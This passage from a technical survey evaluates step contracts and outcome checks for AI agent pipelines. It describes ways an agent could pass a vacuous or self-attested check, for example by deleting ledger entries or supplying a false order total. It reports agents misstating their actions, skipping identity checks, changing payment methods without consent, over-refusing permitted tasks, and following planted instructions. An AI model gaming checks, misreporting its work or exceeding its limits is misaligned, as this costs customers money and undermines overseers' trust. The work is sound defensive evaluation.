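For the refund, suppose the agent finds the right order in 98 percent of runs, obtains a valid approval in 97 percent of those, and reports the refund correctly in 99 percent of the runs that passed both stages. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 94.1 percent. This calculation is correct only if the company measured each later rate on the runs that had passed the earlier stages.

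Bensalem and colleagues consider these probabilities hard to estimate. Each step depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical bounds for independent samples don't apply. The uncertainty grows with every layer, and the company has to measure everything again when it changes the model. Their position paper has an illustrative example but no experiments, so it doesn't show how tight such guarantees would be in practice.

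*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tests another way to get a guarantee when nobody has run the full pipeline. It measures how often groups of components succeed on the same task, then computes the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. For four workers using the same model, data on single workers and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6 percent, and adding data on groups of three raised this to 41.2 percent. All four succeeded in 53.3 percent of the 717 recorded tasks. A company that can run the whole pipeline can count its successes directly, which is much simpler.

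The paper also warns against fitting a statistical model of the dependence. In a simulation where the model had the wrong form but matched all the data on single components and pairs, a supposed 95 percent lower bound was valid in 36 percent of trials with 250 runs. With 2,000 runs it was valid in only 1 percent, because the additional data narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong value.

### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

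The formulas treat a check's error rate as known. *Bounded Loops* describes two kinds of defect that can make the true rate much higher than a developer expects, even though every line of the check looks correct.

The first, vacuity, occurs when a check passes because what it should examine is absent. One of the researchers' own checks required that an account ledger's debits equal its credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The prompt forbade this, but no check enforced the ban.

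A checker for invented legal citations had a less obvious form of the defect. It built its search pattern from a list of known court reporters and then looked up each citation it found. A made-up citation to a reporter that wasn't on the list didn't match the pattern, so the checker found no citations to verify and passed the document.

C4 has the same weakness. A response without figures passes it, just as a refusal passes AgentLTL's grounding rule. C4 also needs to require that the response state the amount whenever a refund was made.

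In general, the remedy is to check that an item exists before testing its properties. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the ledger check so that it fails if any original transaction is missing. This is stricter than requiring a non-empty ledger, because it also catches an agent that deletes only the awkward entries. But requiring too much content would cause false rejects.

The second defect is self-attestation, in which the agent being checked supplies the value that decides the verdict. Suppose C1 compared the refund with an order total that the agent had supplied in the call. The agent could refund 50 dollars on the 38-dollar order and pass by giving the total as 50. The comparison would be correct, and requiring the total to be present would not help. The check has to take the total from the order database.

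The researchers found three such defects in their own software. In one, the software required a written reason for every pass, but it checked whether the reason was empty by calling a function that the reason itself supplied. A faulty check could therefore provide an empty reason whose function reported that it contained text. In another, an installer test ran against a stand-in that always reported success, although many real systems refuse that kind of installation.

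Two commercial coding agents that had not written the software found these defects during an audit. The researchers' automated tests could not have produced them, because those tests damage only the agent's work, not the surrounding software.

### Measuring a check

To estimate α, a developer needs work that the check should reject. Faults that the check's author invents are a poor test, since the author probably wrote the check with the same faults in mind. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made damaged copies, called mutants, of work that their checks had accepted. The type of change determines the correct verdict for each mutant. Simple programs made most of the mutants, and five AI agents wrote the rest after reading what each task was for. Neither the programs nor the agents had access to the checks.

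The researchers applied this to a catalogue of 69 agent tasks, mostly with handwritten checks that had already passed review and shipped. They counted 47 defects:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted bad work | 20 |
| Still accepted bad work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Reported bad work as a broken check | 11 |
| Rejected good work | 2 |

The paper's abstract reports 47 defective gates, its term for checks. But 47 is the number of regression tests, and some of them may concern the same check before and after a repair. The paper also attributes all 47 to vacuity, which can't be right for the two checks that rejected good work.

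At one stage of the measurement, 84 of 233 mutants received no verdict because the checks reported themselves as broken. The false-accept rate excluded these mutants, which included the hard cases, so it looked perfect.

After repairing the defects, the researchers found no false accepts among 209 bad mutants. They then left the checks unchanged and tried a new family of mutants:

| Test | Bad work accepted | 95 percent interval | Good work rejected |
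|---|---|---|---|
| Original mutants, after the repairs | 0 of 209 | At most 1.8% | 0 of 62 |
| New family, same checks | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 14.4% to 35.4% | 0 of 35 |

Simple programs had made most of the original mutants by emptying files or replacing their whole content. The new mutants kept the structure of a file but lacked its substance. One, for example, had the headings of a data-protection agreement with no text under them. The researchers had once repaired a check that missed this kind of change, but had not applied the repair to three similar checks.

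The new test first showed 21 false accepts among 67 mutants. The researchers then found that seven of these mutants still met their task's requirement and removed them from both counts, leaving 14 false accepts among 60 mutants. For example, one task required tests without fixed waiting times, and deleting the body of a test also deletes the wait.

Because the faults were constructed, neither zero nor 23.3 percent estimates how often these checks would fail in real use. The upper limit of 1.8 percent applies only to further faults of the kinds already tested. The 23.3 percent result is still strong evidence that a perfect score on the tests used to repair a check is a poor measure of the check's quality.

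It also shows why α predicts individual cases poorly. A deterministic check that fails to detect missing text under a heading will fail every time, and an agent that discovers this flaw can exploit it on every run.

### Wrong contracts

A check can apply its contract correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the contract is wrong. A contract that is too strict blocks good work, and one that is too permissive lets bad work through. Retries don't help, because every attempt is checked against the same contract.

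Liao and colleagues sorted TraceGrant's 97 generated contracts for AgentDojo by how they differed from the reference contracts, which the annotators had prepared without seeing the generated ones:

| Generated contract, compared with the reference | Number |
|---|---|
| No material difference | 86 |
| Different form, same effect | 6 |
| Too strict | 5 |
| Too permissive | 0 |

If these tasks were a random sample, zero in 97 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.8 percent. The result also depends on which differences count as material. In the 21 Slack tasks, only 81 percent of the rules about where critical arguments may come from matched the reference exactly.

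The annotators could consult the benchmark's official solutions and scoring code, which a company would not have for its own requests. Even so, the comparison did not reveal the gap that the forged landlord's notice exploited.

Xiao and colleagues provide evidence from a larger set of runs. They replayed their contracts for SOPBench, the benchmark of customer-service procedures, on recorded runs of 23 models from 2024 and 2025. The contracts wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5 percent for the worst. Four of the models show the range:

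| Model | Safe runs flagged | Unsafe runs caught | Number of unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 100% | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 74.3% | 417 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 416 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 54.7% | 95 |

These rates are for the whole set of contracts, so they already include any overlap between errors. No single contract can have wrongly flagged more of the same runs than the whole set did. The 18.2 percent figure for 20 independent checks is therefore far too high for these contracts, which mostly test plain facts such as whether a tool was called or a limit was exceeded.

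False accepts are a much bigger problem, because the contracts missed 45 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's unsafe runs. Gaps in coverage caused nearly all the misses on this benchmark. More contracts could close those gaps, but the study did not test whether a larger set would still flag so few safe runs.

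## Checking steps or only results: the evidence

Contracts on steps miss violations that developers did not foresee. A check on the result alone avoids this problem because it needs no rule about how the agent reaches that result. If a database query for the 38-dollar refund were enough, developers could skip most of the work of writing contracts.

### The case for checking results

In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic advises against testing for an exact sequence of tool calls. It found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not anticipate. Anthropic thinks it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took.

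Researchers who compare runs with a reference solution have met the same problem. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) reports that a data set with one reference route per request left out other valid routes. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises most existing evaluators of agent runs for penalising such routes.

Mohammadi found that a rule requiring tools in a fixed order can wrongly flag many runs. On the simulated refund desk, the rule caught all 50 runs with a wrong lookup and raised no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. When an actual agent did the work, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that a checker with eight narrower rules had passed. The scripted runs could not reveal this problem because they all followed nearly the same six steps.

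This objection applies mainly to checks that require a run to match one reference run. C2 accepts any route in which the approval comes before the refund. An LLM judge can also accept different routes. The judge in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) looks for defects such as a missing prerequisite and ignores differences from the reference. On 54 correct plans that departed from the reference, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human reviewers 92.6 percent of the time, about the same as on all plans.

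Outcome checks can also take less work to write and maintain. Elkoussy and Perez generated the constraints for their benchmark from reference runs, but they point out that in real deployments domain experts would have to write them. Contracts also depend on the tools. The contract library of Xiao and colleagues works with a different model only if the tool interface stays the same. If a company splits its refund tool into one for cards and one for gift cards, the database query does not change, but someone has to revise C1 and C2. Otherwise, the agent can issue unchecked refunds through the new tool.

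Checking only results no longer saves work when someone has to determine the right result for each task. For 93 tasks in tau2-bench, people wrote 1,145 criteria by hand, about 12 per task. A company cannot write new criteria for every customer request, whereas the 37 policy rules that Xiao and colleagues wrote for the same benchmark apply to every run in a domain. Outcome checks take the least work where one general test of success exists, such as a test suite for a program.

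Checks on results can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy for a flight-booking task in tau2-bench and worked out a better solution for the user, but failed the test as written. Since tau2-bench scores the final database and what the agent told the user, a check on the result probably rejected this solution. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Fixing this and other faults, and giving the model a less restrictive framework, raised Opus 4.5's score from 42 to 95 percent.

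Anthropic's advice is about tests run during development, without real users. A forbidden refund in such a test changes only a test database, so failing to catch it does little harm, while rejecting a clever solution gives a misleading score. In live service, failing to catch the refund costs money. Even Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent checks for required tool calls as well as the outcome, though it does not require the calls to follow a set order.

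### The case for checking steps

The best argument for step checks is that they can prevent harm. C2 blocks an unapproved refund, whereas a database query finds it only after the money has moved.

Step checks also help engineers find the cause of a failure. If the refund is missing from the database, the query does not show whether the agent looked up the wrong order, failed to get approval or ignored an error. In Mohammadi's test, a 14-billion-parameter judge that read the whole trace named the exact faulty step for 84 percent of the faults it detected.

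Reading long traces with a language model is getting cheaper. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shortens each trace to fit a fixed budget, marks likely signs of failure, and calls a judge once. The method cost about a sixth as much as AgentRx, another trace evaluator, and took less than an eighth of the time. Its agreement with human annotators on where failures occurred was also 20 to 35 percentage points higher on one set of traces and up to 23 points higher on retail tasks.

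A judge of this kind is better suited to diagnosis than to blocking responses automatically. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of runs were faulty, nearly half of the runs it flagged would be correct.

Some procedures are also legal requirements or obligations to the customer. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a medical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications. The agent has failed even if its recommendation is right. An identity check is similar. If the agent skips it, the database shows the requested refund whether the caller is the real customer or an impostor, so an outcome check passes both runs.

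Researchers had earlier compared feedback on each step (process supervision) with feedback on the final answer alone (outcome supervision) when training models on mathematics. According to Mohammadi, Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that models needed feedback on the steps to get their reasoning right, even when both methods produced similar rates of wrong final answers. Mohammadi also reports that Lightman and colleagues later found that feedback on the steps trained better verifiers.

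### How many successes break the rules

Corrupt successes show how much an outcome check overlooks. In March 2026, Cao and colleagues measured them with a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in tau-bench. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read each transcript and checked six things:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
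- Its statements about the policy were correct.
- It reported data from the tools correctly.
- Its claims about its own actions were true.
- It respected the user's stated wishes.
- It answered the user's questions.

A run counted as a clean success only if it reached the right result and passed all six. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Domain | Model | Successes | Clean successes | Share of successes that were corrupt |
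|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Counting violations changes which model looks better. In retail, Mistral has more successes than Kimi but fewer without violations. Counting violations also makes reliability look much worse. GPT-5 reached the right result in all four attempts on 58 percent of retail tasks, but did so without violations on only 24 percent.

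The judge's flags were mostly correct. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed 124. In a separate random sample of 150 flagged errors, they confirmed 134. Neither test measured how many violations the judge missed, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

Only a minority of the errors would have broken a rule about actions. In the airline cases, policy breaches in the agent's actions or decisions made up 35 percent of GPT-5's errors, 30 percent of Kimi's and 24 percent of Mistral's. Most of the rest were false statements about the policy, the data or the agent's own actions. In one run, Kimi changed a reservation correctly in the database but told the customer that the 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m., which would have meant a six-hour wait at the airport. A rule about tool calls could not catch this error, but a check like C4 could if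 the pipeline applied it to every message and converted between time formats.

The same run contained an error that a trace contract could have prevented. The customer had asked to use a certificate. When the booking system refused it, the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking.

Flaws in tau-bench itself caused some of the apparent successes and failures. In one task, a simulated customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 refused and later offered a new booking, which the policy permits. The customer accepted, but the same message contained the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking.

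The run received full marks. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the benchmark compares the whole database with an expected state in which nothing changes. But the task's written criteria required only that the agent leave the original reservation alone. Cao and colleagues found similar flaws in a few other cases. These flaws do not overturn the main result, but they show that an outcome check, too, can reject a valid route if the check's author imagined only one acceptable result.

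*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher share of corrupt successes for one model on tau2-bench. The paper describes AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then judge the trace against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83 percent) broke at least one rule.

Breaches of the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn accounted for 449 of 723 violations and appeared in 128 of the model's 140 runs. GPT-4.1 broke the rule 29 times and o4-mini never did, so the problem probably reflects a habit of one model family more than a general weakness of agents.

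More serious violations include seven instances in which o4-mini went ahead with account changes without verifying the customer's identity, and 11 in which Claude did arithmetic without the calculator tool its instructions required. AgentPex also compares each run with a plan that a language model predicted from the request, and violations found this way are harder to assess. It flagged one run because the agent did not look up two reservations again after they were cancelled. Looking again is sensible, but a predicted step is weaker grounds for a violation than a written policy, and relying on one brings back the problem of a single reference route.

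Runs that failed the outcome test got lower AgentPex scores for following rules about replies, but the scores were only loosely related to outcomes. They separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AgentPex cannot replace hand-written outcome criteria, partly because some database errors are not visible in the conversation.

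**Without the dominant rule.** Xiao and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 and three other models on tau2-bench, where the same rule reduced Claude 3.7's joint score to zero. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of tasks with the right outcome in all four attempts, followed by the joint score, which counts only those with no violation in any attempt.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
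|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, all rules | 59.6 → 0 | 36.0 → 0 | 25.4 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7, without that rule | 59.6 → 59 | 36.0 → 26 | 25.4 → 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 → 46.5 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 19.3 → 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 → 13.2 | 26.0 → 14.0 | 17.5 → 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 → 41.2 | 38.0 → 30.0 | 26.3 → 12.3 |

In retail, dropping one rule removes almost all of the gap for Claude. In the other two domains, about a quarter of the tasks Claude reliably got right involved some other violation. The o4-mini model lost more than half of its reliable telecom tasks. In 46 percent of its successful telecom runs, it took an action before looking up the customer's data usage.

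Corrupt success is therefore common even when the most trivial rule is excluded, but a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which rules it covers. The contracts of Xiao and colleagues test only tool names, arguments and order, so they would pass the run with the wrong departure time. Cao and colleagues count that run as corrupt, along with runs in which the agent merely left a question unanswered. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow procedures better.

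### Right answers by the wrong route, and the reverse

Elkoussy and Perez compared answers and procedure on synthetic tasks with a known correct procedure and answer. Without any enforcement, the seven models scored as follows:

| Model | Correct answers | Average compliance score | Checks on overall order passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 15.3% |
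| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 11.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 68.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 11.1% |

The second-ranked model is DeepSeek-V4-Pro by answer accuracy alone and Qwen3-Next-80B by compliance alone, although Qwen3-Next-80B gave more wrong answers than right ones.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly used the right tools with the right arguments, and its failures were mainly in the order of calls. It passed about 95 percent or more of the checks on branches, arguments and the number of calls. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often take shortcuts, such as making calls at the same time when the procedure requires them in sequence.

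Whether that is a serious fault depends on why the order matters. The tools in this benchmark only did arithmetic, and a program derived the constraints from one reference run per task. Doing two independent sums in a different order does no harm, but issuing a refund before it is approved defeats the purpose of the rule. The benchmark shows that answer accuracy and compliance can differ widely, but its compliance scores don't measure how many of the violations would have done harm.

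Qwen3-Next-80B scored highest of all the models on order and passed 94 percent of the checks on exact arguments, yet most of its final answers were wrong.

### What step checks cost and prevent

The most favourable evidence for step checks comes from a live test by Xiao and colleagues on SOPBench, the benchmark of customer-service procedures. Some tasks ask for something the procedure permits, and others for something it forbids. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked on 40 tasks in each of seven domains under four setups:

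| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | 1.96 s |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s longer |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s longer |
| Contracts (ContrAgent) | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s longer |

The agent in the first row had never received the procedure, so the rise from 32 to 98 percent overstates what contracts add to a normal pipeline. Contracts blocked only slightly more of the forbidden tasks than putting the procedure in the prompt did. Their main advantage was that they interfered less with permitted requests, many of which the agent with the long prompt refused.

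This advantage depends on the number of rules. In the next table, each cell gives the percentage of permitted tasks completed, followed by the percentage of forbidden tasks blocked:

| Constraints in the task | Procedure in the prompt | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 87 / 100 | 78 / 100 |
| 3–4 | 62 / 98 | 77 / 100 |
| 5–6 | 73 / 83 | 86 / 100 |
| 7–9 | 48 / 90 | 83 / 92 |
| 10 or more | 18 / 84 | 100 / 100 |

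With one or two constraints, the prompt worked better than the contracts. It blocked every forbidden task and let the agent complete more of the permitted ones. With ten or more, the agent with the prompt completed fewer than a fifth of the permitted tasks. Contracts also depended less on the model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they still blocked 98 percent of forbidden tasks, while the prompt blocked only 45 percent. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks under both.

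These results call for some caution. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and the software grew out of the company's open-source product. The researchers also built the contracts from the benchmark's published procedures, which are more precise than most company policies. A newer model might need less help, since only 14 of GPT-5's recorded runs on this benchmark were unsafe.

On tau2-bench, with 43 contracts loaded, the median check took 0.59 milliseconds on a laptop, and 99 percent finished within 1.4 milliseconds. Most of the extra 0.135 seconds per SOPBench task therefore probably came from something other than the checks, such as the agent trying again after a block. AgentPex, by comparison, needs about nine model calls, 139 seconds and 1.9 cents per trace, which is acceptable for reviewing finished runs but too slow for a check before each refund.

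**What step checks leave to the final response.** The same contract method worked well against planted instructions in AgentDojo, but only where the attack needed a tool. On recorded runs of GPT-4o, the contracts would have cut successful attacks from 47.7 to 11.1 percent and made one harmless task fail. A classifier cut them to 8 percent, but the agent then completed only 41.9 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 71.8 percent under the contracts. The contracts took their list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, an advantage a company would not have.

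Of the missed attacks, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to put the attacker's text in its reply. More rules about tool calls would not stop either kind. A completeness check on the final response could detect the abandoned task. The planted text is harder to catch, because C4 would accept any figure in it that also appears in a tool's output. The pipeline would need to check whether the response answers the user's request and whether its evidence comes from a trustworthy source.

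**The cost in completed tasks.** A strict system can also prevent legitimate work. Liao and colleagues compared TraceGrant, which checks the agent's authority, actions and results, with an undefended agent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, a second test of planted instructions:

| Benchmark | System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
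| AgentDojo | Undefended | 85.3% | 73.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | TraceGrant | 80.7% | 77.3% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Undefended | 84.0% | 42.0% | 85.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | TraceGrant | 80.5% | 83.0% | 0% |

Without an attack, TraceGrant cost 4.6 percentage points on AgentDojo and 3.5 on Agent Security Bench. Under attack, it completed more tasks than the undefended agent. If completed tasks were all that mattered, TraceGrant would pay off on AgentDojo only if about half of all runs were under attack:

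4.6 / (4.6 + 4.2) ≈ 0.52

On Agent Security Bench, the same calculation gives 8 percent. Few companies face attacks in half of their runs, so on tasks like AgentDojo's the case for TraceGrant depends on how much harm the attacks it stops would do, and one unauthorized bank transfer can easily do more harm than several unfinished tasks.

The zero on Agent Security Bench is less informative than it looks, because attacks there work by adding a malicious tool, and TraceGrant fixed its list of permitted tools before the attack added one.

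Other designs reduce task completion more. In the same AgentDojo test, agents using AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, completed only 55.8 percent of tasks when there was no attack, and 2.5 percent of attacks still succeeded. Liao and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves with the released configurations, and the systems' developers might have tuned them better for these tasks. Agent-C, by contrast, slightly raised the share of tasks that its agents completed in compliance with the policy. The effect of checking steps on task completion therefore depends on how well the rules fit the task and whether a blocked agent can find another way to complete it.

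### Matching the check to the task

Three properties of a task largely decide which checks are worth having. If nobody can undo an action, the check must come before it. If no program can observe the result, the pipeline has to rely on the trace and the text of the response. The variety of valid routes determines how much a contract should prescribe. Where many routes are acceptable, contracts should forbid particular harmful steps and leave the rest to the agent. Where a law or policy prescribes the route, a trace contract can test it directly. The recommendations in this table are inferences from the studies above:

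| Can someone undo the action? | Can a program observe the result? | Valid routes | Suitable checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Many | Outcome check | Fixing a bug in a private copy of a program that has a good test suite |
| Yes | Yes | Prescribed | Outcome check, and trace contracts at the end of the run | Changing a setting that a second engineer must review |
| Yes | No | Many | End-of-run checks on support and completeness | Drafting a research summary |
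| No | Yes | Many | Step contracts before the irreversible calls, then an outcome check | Booking a trip within a budget |
| No | Yes | Prescribed | Step and trace contracts before the call, then an outcome check | Paying a refund that needs approval |
| No | No | Many or prescribed | Contracts before the call, end-of-run checks before sending, and human approval if the stakes are high | Sending medical advice to a patient |
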